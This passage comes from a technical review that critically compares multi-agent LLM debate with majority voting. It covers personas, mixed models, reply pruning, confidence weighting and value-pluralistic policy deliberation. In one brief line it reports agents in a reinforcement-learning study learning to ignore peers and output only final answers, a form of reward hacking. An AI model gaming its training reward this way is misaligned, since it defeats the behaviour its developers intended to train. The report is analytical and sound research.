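| Mixed models, no personas | 83.3% | 1.25 |
| Mixed models, different personas | 85.9% | 1.52 |

Personas raised $K^*$ three times as much as mixed models did, but accuracy fell slightly with personas and rose with mixed models. Choosing between the two by $K^*$ would therefore have favored personas, the less accurate option.

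Across all tests and settings, $K^*$ correlated with accuracy at about 0.4. Team size and team type together explained 6.2 percent of the variation in accuracy, and adding $K^*$ raised this to 20.9 percent. Yang and colleagues shuffled the data 1,000 times to show that the correlation wasn't due to chance. But their baseline leaves out which test the agents were taking, and the tests differ enormously in difficulty. If agents happen to write more varied replies on some of the easier tests, that alone would produce a correlation, and shuffling can't rule this out.

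When they compute $K^*$ over only the agents that answered correctly, the relationship is stronger, explaining 39.3 percent of the variation. They take this as evidence that varied correct reasoning is what drives performance. This measure requires the answer key, and it partly measures accuracy itself, because it must equal 1 when only one agent is correct and can rise only when more agents are right.

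### The limit on what a team can learn

Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical account in terms of information. Let $X$ be the question, $Y$ the right answer and $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ the replies. The uncertainty about the answer before anyone replies is $H(Y \mid X)$, which is two bits if four options look equally likely. The replies can't remove more uncertainty than there was:

$$I(Z_1, \dots, Z_n; Y \mid X) \le H(Y \mid X).$$

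(Strictly, the question about the coat already determines its answer, so the uncertainty has to be that of a reader who can't work it out.)

This limit is the same for one agent and for sixteen, so it doesn't favour diversity. The tighter limit for agents that answer independently doesn't either. Under that limit, the replies together carry at most the sum of the information each would carry alone. Suppose a reply from a strong model carries one bit and a reply from a weak model half a bit. Four strong replies could carry up to four bits, but two strong and two weak ones only three. As long as the total stays below $H(Y \mid X)$, the tighter limit is highest when every agent uses the better model.

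Diversity matters because replies overlap. If the replies are independent once the question and the right answer are given, the new information in reply $i$ is

$$I(Z_i; Y \mid X, Z_{<i}) = I(Z_i; Y \mid X) - I(Z_i; Z_{<i} \mid X),$$

where $Z_{<i}$ stands for all the earlier replies. The last term is the overlap, and Yang and colleagues argue that copies of one model have more of it. To turn this into a curve, they assume that a team has $K$ separate sources of evidence and that each has the same probability $\alpha$ of revealing any given piece of the evidence the answer depends on. The expected share of the uncertainty that remains is then at most $(1-\alpha)^K$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, one source leaves up to 70 percent of the uncertainty, two leave 49 percent and four leave 24 percent, so each additional source helps less than the one before.

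The curve matches the diminishing returns in the experiments, but it rests on assumptions that Yang and colleagues call idealised. A source in their model either reveals a piece of true evidence or reveals nothing. It can't mislead, whereas a confident argument that equal percentages cancel can. The proof also concerns the theoretical number $K$ and doesn't establish that $K^*$ measures it. Finally, the proof is about the information in the transcript, not the team's answer. Three replies of 200 euros and one correct calculation of 192 contain everything a careful reader needs, but a vote still gives 200.

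### Eleven steps from similar to different personas

Ferreira and colleagues ran more than 5,500 debates and controls with 23 open models from eleven families, ranging from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. The agents answered 100 questions on each of four tests and wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists. The table gives averages over the 23 models on the four tests, for debates with three agents and three rounds and for the matched vote. The last column uses the most different personas available for each model.

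| Test | One agent | Vote over nine answers | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% |

Without personas, debate tied with the vote on three tests and lost by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA, while using 3.4 times as many tokens in total. A tie is roughly what the martingale result, which Zhu and colleagues also cite, would predict. Giving the agents different temperatures, the simplest way to make copies differ, changed the vote's scores by less than half a point.

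The debates got worse with personas. This could mean that very different agents fail to understand each other, or that any persona does harm, however similar the agents are. To separate the two explanations, Ferreira and colleagues wrote fifty personas and looked at all 19,600 possible groups of three for each model. They compared the model's own representations of the persona descriptions and used the determinant of the similarity matrix to measure how different the personas in a group were. For two personas with similarity $c$, the determinant is $1 - c^2$, so it is 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 and reaches 1 when the descriptions have nothing in common. This measure compares descriptions before any agent has answered, whereas $K^*$ uses the same kind of matrix to compare what agents have written.

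For each model, they then picked the most alike group, the most different group and nine spaced evenly through the ranking in between, and had each group debate. Accuracy stayed flat or rose a little as the groups became more different, whereas it should have fallen if difference were doing the damage. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a debate without personas for the most alike and most different groups.

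| Task | Most similar personas | Most different personas |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| MMLU | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −7.3 | −4.4 |
| Biographies | −7.1 | −3.8 |

(For the biographies, the score is the share of checkable claims that a panel of judge models found to be true.)

Ferreira and colleagues call the loss a "persona tax" and suggest that playing a persona uses capacity that a small model needs to answer the question. As evidence, they found that stronger models tended to lose less (a rank correlation of 0.46). Description length explained under 9 percent of the variation between personas, so longer prompts aren't the main cause. But they didn't measure capacity, and stronger models might instead be better at ignoring unhelpful instructions.

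They also suggest that different personas help slightly by making the agents' errors less alike. But they found that agents with very different personas disagreed no more in the opening round than agents with nearly identical ones, which fits this explanation poorly.

The personas themselves may explain part of the ladder. Moving up it changes which three personas are used as well as how different they are, and the losses from individual personas varied over a range of 21 points. The most similar groups, at the bottom of the ladder, consisted of evaluators who each judge everything by one criterion. If those personas are especially bad for answering exam questions, these groups would do badly for a reason unrelated to similarity. Giving all three agents the same persona, and repeating this for many personas, would help separate the effect of similarity from that of the personas themselves.

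Some averages also depend heavily on single models. With the most different personas, Ministral-3-8B fell from 72 to 39 percent on CommonsenseQA, and without it the average loss would be 3.1 points instead of 4.4. Phi-4 rose from 66 to 93 percent on arithmetic. The persona debates ran at a temperature of 1.0 and the debates without personas at temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0. This difference could account for some of the loss, but the temperature test with votes suggests the effect is small.

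The largest model, Llama-4-Scout, did better with personas. Its most diverse persona team scored 87 percent on MMLU and 91 percent on CommonsenseQA, compared with 83 and 89 percent for its vote over nine answers. Ferreira and colleagues take this as a hint that larger models can adopt a persona without losing accuracy, but they warn against concluding much from one model. The team led by four questions on MMLU and two on CommonsenseQA, and it lost to the vote on GSM8K, 94 percent to 96. With personas, the much smaller Gemma-4-12B also beat its own vote on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, by three questions and one.

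### Mixed teams against their own members' votes

Ferreira and colleagues also ran a vote by the same mixed team as a control, which Zhang and colleagues' results for Heter-MAD lacked. For a three-round debate between models A, B and C, the control takes three independent answers from each model and counts all nine as votes.

They formed 80 such teams from 19 of their models, covering every combination of strong, middling and weak members. The debates averaged 88.4 percent and the votes 89.4. The debates trailed by an average of 1.04 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.52 to 1.61. This interval accounts for the choice of teams but not the choice of questions, though a second set of questions gave a similar deficit of 0.93 points. Giving more weight to the more accurate members increased the votes' lead to 1.35 points.

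Debate came closest to helping in teams where every member was strong, which scored 93.7 percent after debating and 93.2 percent by voting. It hurt teams with one middling and two weak members most, leaving them 2.9 points below their voting score. In five-agent teams with four different models, debate and voting tied overall. When the weakest model filled two of the five places, debate beat voting by 2.8 points on MMLU, but this was its only significant win in twenty such comparisons.

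Debate overturned 63.7 percent of the wrong majorities in mixed teams' opening answers, compared with 42.9 percent in single-model teams. This is the best evidence in either study that mixing models makes a team less likely to stay with an early mistake. However, the mixed teams' wrong majorities may have been easier to overturn. When two weak models outvote a strong one, the strong model has already given the right answer, whereas a question that three copies of one model all get wrong is usually too hard for that model. Ferreira and colleagues also give no interval for the difference.

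A high rate of overturned majorities doesn't guarantee a large gain either. Over ten of the mixed teams, a vote on the three opening answers was right 84.6 percent of the time. If debate had corrected 63.7 percent of the remaining errors and done no harm, accuracy would have risen to about 94 percent. It rose to 87.2 percent after one exchange and hardly changed after that. Either many overturned majorities gave way to other wrong answers or to ties, or debate also overturned right majorities, or these ten teams corrected themselves less often than the rest. The first exchange did improve accuracy, whereas the mixed teams tested by Wynn and colleagues mostly lost it. But in these experiments, adding six independent answers to the first three overturned wrong majorities at least as well as discussion did.

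Mixed teams had one practical advantage, which was that a weak or middling team could beat its best member's single answer. In 19 combinations of team and test, such a team did so by at least ten points after debating, with an average gain of 13.5 points. Voting by the same members gained 16.4 points, even though Ferreira and colleagues had picked the cases where debate did well. They therefore recommend pooling votes from several small models. To tell how much mixing models helped, though, one would want to compare these results with nine answers from the best member alone, because part of the gain comes from having nine answers.

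### When the transcript no longer fits

Ferreira and colleagues nearly published a much larger deficit for debate because of a technical fault. A model can take in and produce only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In a debate, the text grows every round, and models that reason at length can write tens of thousands of tokens per reply. When the other agents' replies filled the window, an agent had no room left to answer. It returned an empty reply, which the scoring program marked wrong.

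This happened to five models, which ran with windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. With seven agents, Qwen3.5-27B left between 93 and 100 percent of its final replies empty on three tasks. As first run, single-model debates trailed the equivalent votes by 1.84 points on average. Leaving out the affected runs reduced this to 0.30 points, and repeating them with a window of 131,000 tokens reduced it to 0.06. The whole apparent disadvantage of debate had come from the window. (The results above use the corrected runs.)

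A similar fault worked in favour of debate on GPQA. Some reasoning models were limited to 4,096 tokens for thinking, and on such hard questions a lone agent often ran out before it reached an answer. Debating agents could build on their peers' replies and finish sooner. Debate appeared to lead the vote by 3.2 points, but with the full thinking budget it trailed by 0.6, a difference small enough to be chance. Such faults can shift results in either direction by as much as the effects researchers are trying to measure. A reported two-point win or loss for debate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many replies were empty or cut off.

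### Where the two studies really disagree

Neither set of data gives good evidence that discussion makes a team more accurate than a vote by the same members. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that two agents can match sixteen is about the make-up of the team rather than the effect of discussion, and it depends on their baseline.

That baseline is the average of three models, one of which is often much weaker than the others. On Formal Logic, pairs of Llama, Qwen and Mistral agents without personas scored 45.2, 38.1 and 35.7 percent when they voted, an average of 39.7. A mixed pair scored 45.2, which beat the average by more than five points but only equalled Llama. The problem is even clearer on GSM8K, where a single agent scored 50.8 percent and a mixed pair 86.5. If two agents were each right 50.8 percent of the time, independently, a perfect judge choosing between their answers would be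 right only 75.8 percent of the time. So the two agents in the pair were almost certainly better than the single agent, and the gain can't all come from their being different.

Yang and colleagues compare the mixed team with the best single model on Formal Logic and report that the mixed team led by 14.3 points with eight agents and personas. But they compare only debates, and debating had badly hurt two of the three single-model teams. Eight Llama agents with personas scored 52.4 percent by voting, just one question fewer than the mixed team's 53.2 percent by debating. The mixed team scored higher, 55.6 percent, when it voted instead. Without personas, mixed teams that voted also beat the best single-model vote on this test by about four to six points at every size above two agents. Mixing models therefore seems to improve voting on this test, which is consistent with what Ferreira and colleagues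 found for weaker teams.

The two studies also count replies differently. Yang and colleagues say they match budgets by the total number of calls, but their tables compare one round of voting with four rounds of debate by the same number of agents. The debate therefore uses more calls, so a tie with voting is a worse result for debate than it appears.

Most scores in Yang and colleagues' tables differ by multiples of about 0.8 points, which implies roughly 126 questions per test. An average over seven tests then has a standard error of a little over one point, so chance could easily explain the 0.6 points that personas added to single-model teams, but probably not the six points they added to mixed teams.

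The studies do conflict on those six points, because personas lowered accuracy on average in Ferreira and colleagues' debates. The wording of the personas may explain the difference. Ferreira and colleagues deliberately chose extreme personas, including a pirate captain, a pre-lingual infant and a Zen master who speaks only in riddles. The code for Yang and colleagues' experiments, SafeRL-Lab's *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, lists problem-solving styles. For mathematics, a "Conservative Verifier" checks each step, and a "Systematic Decomposer" splits the problem into parts. These read more like useful instructions than characters, and Ferreira and colleagues say they haven't tested personas suited to the task.

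If this is right, Yang and colleagues' personas may have helped by improving each agent's prompt, whether or not the agents differed. A side result on Formal Logic hints at this. Without personas, two gpt-5-mini agents got no questions right by voting, and sixteen got 6.3 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so most of these replies probably had no answer that the program could read. With personas, two agents got 35.7 percent and sixteen got 49.2 percent. The persona prompts must have changed something more basic than how varied the team's ideas were, perhaps the format or length of the replies.

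Temperature is another possible explanation. SafeRL-Lab's code defaults to a temperature of zero. If the experiments used that setting, then, as in Chan and colleagues' test, the personas may only have supplied variation that ordinary sampling provides without them.

The code already has options for two controls that would help settle this. One replaces the personas with neutral text of the same length, and the other gives every agent the same persona. To show how much of the conflict comes from the personas' wording, a test could run both sets on the same models at the same temperature and compare each with a vote over the same number of answers.

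## Selecting for different answers and reasoning methods

Personas and mixed models make the agents different, but their answers may still be the same. A designer can also use identical copies of one model and select differing replies to start the debate or reach the next round, or tell each copy to reason in a different way. This avoids the problems caused by a weak partner or a distracting persona. But selecting replies for their differences doesn't identify which ones are right.

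### Pruning replies between rounds

Estornell and Liu, whose theorems describe how repeated replies drown out the rest, propose to remove the repetition. After each round, a program picks $k$ of the $n$ replies, and the agents see only those. In diversity pruning, it picks the replies that differ most in the concepts they suggest. If $D(\theta \mid z)$ is the distribution over concepts that a reader would infer from reply $z$, the program chooses

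$$Z' = \underset{Z \subset Z^{(t)},\; |Z| = k}{\arg\max} \sum_{z_i, z_j \in Z} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(D(\theta \mid z_i),\, D(\theta \mid z_j)\bigr).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

The agent in the coat example begins 60 percent sure of the right method and treats each reply as four-to-one evidence. Five replies of 200 euros and one of 192 make it more than 99 percent sure of the wrong method. With $k = 2$, pruning keeps one reply of each kind, since identical replies have no divergence between them. The two offset each other, and the agent stays 60 percent sure of the right method. With five replies of 192 and one of 200, the agent would have become more than 99 percent sure of the right method, but pruning leaves it at 60 percent there too. Estornell and Liu's theorem about diversity pruning covers only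 the case that favours pruning, in which at least half the agents share a misconception.

Quality pruning is meant to supply the missing judgement by keeping the replies whose concepts lie closest to those suggested by the question. Estornell and Liu claim in a further theorem that this makes the right answer more likely. The printed proof shows only that the distances of the removed replies add up to zero or more, which is true whichever replies the program removes. The claim needs the assumption that replies closer to the question are more often right. That assumption is doubtful for misconceptions, because Estornell and Liu define a misconception as a wrong concept that the model treats as a better explanation of the question than the right one.

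Nobody can compute these distributions for a real model, so the program instead compares the texts' meanings numerically, as Reza did with debaters' positions. This measures whether a reply is on topic, so the mistaken reply "The changes cancel, so the coat costs 200 euros" is about as close to the question as the correct calculation. Estornell and Liu warn that the substitute works poorly for arithmetic, where any two calculations look alike.

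Their remaining intervention, misconception refutation, rewrites replies instead of removing them. A model lists the errors in each reply, much as the critic does, and another call corrects them with as few changes as possible. The agents read only the corrected version.

The full method pools all replies so far, keeps the better half by quality, prunes these for diversity to at most as many replies as there are agents, and then refutes those that remain. With six agents, quality pruning leaves three replies before the first exchange, six before the second and nine before the third. Diversity pruning keeps up to six, so in the algorithm as printed it removes nothing until the third exchange, by which time agents have often settled. This delay fits Estornell and Liu's observation that the method's advantage over ordinary debate typically appears in later rounds.

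### What each part contributes

In each test, six copies of one model debated for ten rounds. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. The table shows accuracy averaged over all four.

| Test | One agent | Ordinary debate | Diversity pruning only | Quality pruning only | Refutation only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-no questions) | 75.8% | 78.0% | 77.5% | 79.0% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
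| MMLU | 61.8% | 64.0% | 59.5% | 61.5% | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 52.3% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 51.8% | 56.5% | 58.0% |
| Arithmetic | 25.5% | 38.3% | 36.3% | 36.8% | 44.0% | 44.5% |

(For Llama 2 on BoolQ, the combined method scores 73 percent in the main results and 70 in the breakdown by part, which the table uses.)

Diversity pruning alone did worse than ordinary debate in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and test. Mistral's score on MMLU fell from 65 to 58 percent, while a single agent scored 66 percent. Estornell and Liu reply that the parts are meant to work together, because variety is useful only after quality pruning has discarded irrelevant replies. That is plausible, since the reply that differs most from the others is often wrong.

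But the breakdown doesn't show that diversity pruning adds anything to the combination. Averaged over all 16 cases, the full method beats ordinary debate by 3.6 points, and refutation alone beats it by 2.1. Finding the source of the other 1.5 points would require a run with quality pruning and refutation but without diversity pruning, which the results don't include.

Refutation also roughly triples the number of calls per round, because it takes two extra calls for every reply the agents read. The experiments include no majority vote, so it is unclear whether the full method does better than a vote over the same number of independent answers.

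The interventions also raised the scores of mixed-model teams in 11 of 12 cases. Only one of those teams, GPT-3.5 with Mistral on BoolQ, outscored a team made up only of its better model and given the same interventions. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) continues this line of work with a rule that keeps messages for their diversity, partly to make debate more efficient.

### Starting from different answers

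Pruning happens after the agents have written their first answers, whereas Zhu and colleagues select answers before the debate begins. They sample ten answers from one model and keep five, picking them one at a time and choosing an answer that isn't already in the pool whenever one remains. The usual debate then starts from these five answers.

Suppose nine of ten answers to the coat question are 200 and one is 192. Five answers picked at random would include the 192 only half the time, whereas this selection always includes it. The other four answers in the debate would still all be 200.

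The selection is harder to defend for a question that most copies get right. Suppose six of the ten answers are right and the other four are wrong in four different ways. A vote over all ten gives the right answer by six votes to one. Even a vote over five of the ten picked at random is right about 98 percent of the time, because the five almost always include the right answer at least twice. The selection instead keeps one right answer and four different wrong ones, each with a single vote. The debate may recover, since the copies still tend towards the right answer when they think again, but the program has discarded their best evidence, which was that six of them agreed.

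Zhu and colleagues offer a proposition in support of their method. Let $S$ be the number of distinct answers in the opening pool and $A_T$ the event that the debate ends on the right one. If $P(A_T \mid S = s)$ never falls as $s$ grows, and the selection makes large values of $S$ more likely, then

$$P(A_T \mid \text{diverse start}) \ge P(A_T \mid \text{random start}).$$

The proof is a standard step, because the average of a function that never falls can't go down when its input shifts upwards. The result therefore depends on whether the first condition holds. It fails in the example with six right answers, because every additional distinct answer in a pool of five is wrong. The condition also fits poorly with Zhu and colleagues' own data, in which agents give more distinct answers on the harder datasets. They illustrate the condition with the chance that at least one answer in the pool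 is right, which is different from the chance that the debate picks a right answer.

The selection clearly does put more right answers into the pool. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of questions on which at least one of the five opening answers was right rose from 0.79 to 0.91, and for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.74 to 0.90. Most of this comes from drawing ten answers. If the ten contain no more than five different answers, the selection keeps every one of them, so it finds a right answer exactly when the ten draws did. A vote over ten could use the same answers. (Qwen's average number of distinct answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61. If both figures cover the same questions, roughly three quarters of the added answers must have been right, which is surprisingly many for answers the model seldom gave.)

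In accuracy, the debates with a diverse start beat the majority vote in 11 of 16 combinations of model and test. Llama gained most on the school science questions of ARC, going from 83.2 to 87.7 percent. On the full MMLU, by far the broadest of the tests, both models fell below the vote:

| Model | One answer | Vote | Ordinary debate | Debate with diverse start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, full MMLU | 73.5% | 76.4% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
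| Llama-3.1-8B, full MMLU | 70.1% | 71.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% |

Losing the signal from the majority answer could explain part of this, since the models get most MMLU questions right. It can't explain all of it, because the same selection helped Qwen on GSM8K, where a single answer is right 91 percent of the time.

Zhu and colleagues take the vote over only the five initial answers, whereas the debate with a diverse start draws ten answers and then adds five revisions in each of four further rounds, for thirty replies in total. They report no vote over ten or thirty answers, so the 11 wins don't come from a comparison with matched budgets.

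The correlation between how much the opening answers differed and how much the debate gained was 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama. Both are statistically significant because the sample has 26,624 cases, but they account for about half a percent and less than a twentieth of a percent of the variation in gains. If answer diversity is what makes a debate succeed, these correlations should be much larger.

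Raising the temperature does not replace selecting for different answers. Sets of five Qwen answers contained an average of 1.18 distinct answers at a temperature of 0.8, 1.45 at 1.0 and 1.42 at 1.2. Higher temperatures changed the wording more than the answer, and Qwen sometimes gave the same answer in Chinese or Korean.

### Weighting replies by confidence

A varied pool of answers helps only if the agents can tell which one to adopt. In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues therefore have each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 10, and train the agents to use one another's ratings. This changes how the debate combines answers, not which ones it starts with.

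Their theorem extends the counting model from *Debate or Vote*. Instead of one point for every reply, an agent adds the writer's confidence $w_j$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If $S$ now stands for the agent's total score, $p$ for its belief in the right answer, and $r_j$ is 1 when reply $j$ is right and 0 otherwise, its new belief is

$$p' = \frac{Sp + \sum_j w_j r_j}{S + \sum_j w_j}.$$

The three agents from before each have a score of 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one. With equal weights, expected belief in the right answer stays at 0.667. If right answers carry a confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3, it rises to 0.738 after one round. If the confidences are swapped, it falls to 0.590. Zhu and colleagues call the rising case a submartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is at least its current value. The theorem guarantees this only if right answers carry more confidence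 on average than wrong ones.

That condition must hold among the answers to a single question, so calibration across a whole test isn't enough. An agent might be well calibrated across a test because it reports high confidence on easy questions and low confidence on hard ones. When five copies of that agent debate one question, they all report about the same confidence, so weighting the answers by confidence changes nothing. On a trick question like the one about the coat, the copies that answer 200 may well be the more confident ones.

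The proof also has a gap, because one step treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. Suppose right answers carry a confidence of 1 half the time and 0.02 otherwise, while wrong answers always carry 0.5. Right answers then have the higher average confidence, 0.51, so the condition holds, but with the same three agents expected belief in the right answer falls slightly. This happens because each increase in confidence moves the reader less than the one before, so a steady 0.5 has a larger average effect than an occasional 1. The theorem holds under the stricter condition that, at every level of confidence, a right answer is at least as likely as a wrong one to exceed it.

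In untrained models, confidence tracks correctness only weakly. On hard questions, Qwen gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 58 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would be 50 percent. Zhu and colleagues first trained the models on confidence figures derived from how often repeated answers agreed. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards, to encourage high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. Qwen's figure rose from 58 to 75 percent, though this was again measured across questions. Further training rewarded ending the debate on the right answer. During this stage the agents learned to ignore each other and write only a final answer, so the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". This reward produces text that refers to the other agents, but it can't guarantee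 that the agents weigh what the others wrote.

With random opening answers, the trained agents beat the vote in 15 of 16 combinations, though the gains on full MMLU were only 0.5 and 0.9 points for the two models. Starting from diverse answers added an average of 0.9 points for Qwen and 0.3 for Llama, but lowered both models' ARC scores by between two and three points. As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained agents to pick the best answer without any reward for confidence. With diverse starts on both sides, the confidence version did better in 15 of 16 cases, by 1.6 points on average, so confidence seems to help. The comparison with the vote is less informative because training might also have improved the vote, and the results don't include a vote by the trained models.

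One debate in the paper suggests the agents learned something other than the weighting in the theorem. The question asks which phase the Moon is in if it sets at noon. Two agents answer waning crescent, two answer full moon and one correctly answers third quarter. Their confidences add up to 5 for the crescent, 6 for the full moon and 2 for third quarter, so weighted counting would have favoured the full moon. Instead, an agent that had answered full moon switches to third quarter and raises its confidence from 3 to 8. It explains that the lone agent's reasoning is the strongest, although its own account of the geometry is muddled.

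### One reasoning method per agent

So far every copy has been free to reason as it likes, and copies of one model tend to reason alike. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning Through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate*, take their title from the psychological term for sticking to a familiar approach when another would work better. They noticed that agents sharing one prompting method could fail a problem in every round and solve it after switching to another. Their design gives each agent its own method for the whole debate:

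- Step-by-step reasoning works through the problem in order.
- Step-back prompting states the general principle first and then applies it. For the coat, this would be that a percentage applies to the current price.
- Program of thoughts has the model write a short Python program. For the coat, `ans = 200 * 1.2 * 0.8` gives 192, and there is no room in it for the idea that the changes cancel.

Such prompts change what an agent does on every question. Unlike the others, the program also uses a computer to do the arithmetic without mistakes.

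Liu and colleagues ran three agents for two rounds on 700 competition problems from MATH and on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. For GPQA they dropped the program method, which suits only calculations.

| Method | MATH, GPT-4o-mini | MATH, Llama 3 70B | GPQA, GPT-4o-mini | GPQA, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over three step-by-step answers | 68.6% | 43.9% | 40.0% | 39.7% |
| Debate, all step by step | 70.6% | 45.6% | 40.4% | 38.6% |
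| Debate, all step-back | 66.0% | 43.7% | 40.2% | 39.5% |
| Debate, all programs | 67.1% | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Debate, different methods | 71.1% | 45.7% | 41.9% | 41.1% |

Debates with different methods beat the vote by 1.4 to 2.6 points, but they used six answers where the vote used three. They beat the best single-method debate by four questions out of 700 for GPT-4o-mini on MATH and by seven out of 448 for each model on GPQA. Llama on MATH got five more questions right when every agent wrote programs than when the agents used different methods. These gaps between debates are small enough to be chance, although three of the four favor using different methods. The abstract's claim that the method "consistently outperforms other methods" is therefore too strong.

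On questions with images, the agents used other methods: one answered directly, one first described the picture as a structured list of objects and relations, and one split the question into smaller ones. In one debate, two agents started out wrong. The agent that described the picture had left out a 30 percent discount, and it corrected its answer after reading the others' solutions. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 85.6 percent with the three different methods, 86.7 percent when all three agents split the question, and 86.6 percent with a simple vote over three answers produced by splitting the question.

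Liu and colleagues answer that nobody knows beforehand which method suits a benchmark, and that the best one on ScienceQA isn't the best on others. Like the argument for mixed models, this is an argument for hedging, and it weakens if the designer can try the methods on sample questions.

The experiments lack a control that takes a vote over one answer from each method, with no exchange between agents. Some indirect evidence suggests that the exchange mattered. In Liu and colleagues' curves, agents with different methods sometimes start behind agents that share one method and overtake them in the second round. Pooling the opening answers can't explain that. Reading the solutions rather than just the answers helped the weakest image model by 1.7 points on ScienceQA. The difference was 0.1 points for Gemini and one question in a hundred for GPT-4o.

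A method from a fixed list may not fit the question, as happened with the program method on GPQA. *DynaDebate* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also tries to make the agents differ, but generates the reasoning paths dynamically. A model that proposes the paths can match them to the problem, but it may also build the same error into several of them. A good test would therefore check whether the paths lead to wrong answers on different questions, and compare the debate with a vote over one answer per path.

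### Training the copies apart

A prompt can make one copy of a model write a program, but that copy still has the same weights as the others. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), by Subramaniam and colleagues, trains the copies further. According to *Unfixing the Mental Set*, the models train on different subsets of the data, with labels supplied by a debate among models, so that each specialises and their responses diversify. This approach lies between prompting and mixing models, because the agents end up with different weights but share the earlier training of the model they started from.

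The training labels come from debates, so they can be wrong. If the debates end on the wrong answer of 200 euros, the copy trained on that question learns the mistake more firmly. Training on debate results can therefore reinforce a shared misconception while making the copies more varied in other respects. *Unfixing the Mental Set* also notes, citing Subramaniam and colleagues, that the improvements become marginal over repeated rounds of fine-tuning. To separate the effect of specialisation from that of extra training, one would compare the specialised copies with an equal number of copies trained on all the data, and have both groups vote as well as debate.

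## Questions without a single right answer: policy and creative work

The coat costs 192 euros whatever the agents value, so a group that agrees on 192 has succeeded. A city's choice between rent control and looser building rules has no single right answer, because people who put security first and people who put growth first can both reason well and still choose differently. If agents representing these people all end up recommending rent control, no answer key can show whether the debate went well. Their agreement may be a failure, because it hides the conflict the city wanted to see.

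For questions without a single right answer, *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) proposes aiming for "meta-consensus", in which participants may still disagree about what to do but understand why they disagree. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that real conflicts of value should stay visible, and that users should be able to tell whether a system changed its view for a reason or to appease someone. *KITA AI* (2026), which describes a system for debating policy, treats a failure to converge as a result worth reporting. Agreement can still be right if one option serves every value best.

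Creative work also has no single right answer, but it needs a different kind of variety, between one output and the next. Someone who asks for a story idea five times wants five different ideas, and may not care whether the agents behind each one agreed.

### Disagreement within a debate and variety across debates

Suppose a planner runs the same housing debate five times. Each time, three agents back rent control, two back public housing and two back deregulation. The agents disagree a lot within each debate, but the split is the same every time. This suits the planner, who wants a stable picture of which values lead to which policies.

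Suppose a writer runs five debates about a short story. In each one the agents agree on a single plot, but the plot is different every time, so the writer still gets five ideas. Keeping agents from agreeing within a debate may therefore do nothing for the writer, and making results vary from run to run may mislead a policy planner.

### A separate model for each value

In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) tested whether mixing models keeps policy agents from all choosing the same option. Sela ran 120 deliberations, half about child welfare and half about housing. In each deliberation, three "champions" each argued for one option, criticised the other two and defended their own. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate, and each ranked the options by an assigned value, such as security, risk tolerance or simplicity, without seeing the others' rankings.

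Sela isolated the evaluators because, in earlier designs, small models that read many critiques switched to whichever option nobody had criticised. Even one relevant counter-argument could make them give up their position. When they reread only their own reasoning, none changed its vote in ten runs.

In 25 runs per question, Mistral-7B played all ten parts. In the other 35, each evaluator ran on a different model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the champions used models from the same pool. The measure of agreement was first-choice concentration. If the most popular option gets $v$ of the seven votes, this is

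$$\frac{v - 7/3}{7 - 7/3},$$

which is 0 for a perfectly even split and 1 when everyone agrees. (The printed formula rounds 7/3 down to 2, but the values listed in the paper fit the version without rounding.)

| Question | One model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% (5.6 votes for the top option) | 46.1% (4.5 votes) |
| Housing | 46.0% (4.5 votes) | 22.9% (3.4 votes) |

Both drops are too large to be chance. On child welfare, though, an intensive family support programme won all 25 single-model runs and still won 32 of the 35 mixed ones. Much of this agreement may have been reasonable, because the programme offered small caseloads and frequent home visits, while one alternative was standard practice with large caseloads.

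In the housing debates, public housing won 23 of the 25 single-model runs. With different models, rent control won 15 runs, public housing 12 and deregulation three, with five ties. Sela counts this as an improvement. But a planner who ran the system twice could get two different winners, and stable results would be more useful here than variety across debates.

Sela also contrasts these results with those from debates on questions that have right answers, where mixed teams still converge. The comparison is imperfect because the agents in those debates read one another's answers and these evaluators didn't.

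### Does the spread come from the values or the models?

If seven evaluators picked among three options at random, their average concentration would be 28.8 percent. The mixed team's concentration on housing was lower, at 22.9 percent, so a low figure alone can't show that the agents disagreed for good reasons.

The evaluators had steady preferences. In the mixed runs, the pragmatist picked public housing 91 percent of the time, and the evaluators for performance and risk tolerance each picked deregulation 74 percent of the time. But each evaluator kept the same model throughout these runs, so its preference could come from the value it was assigned or from the model.

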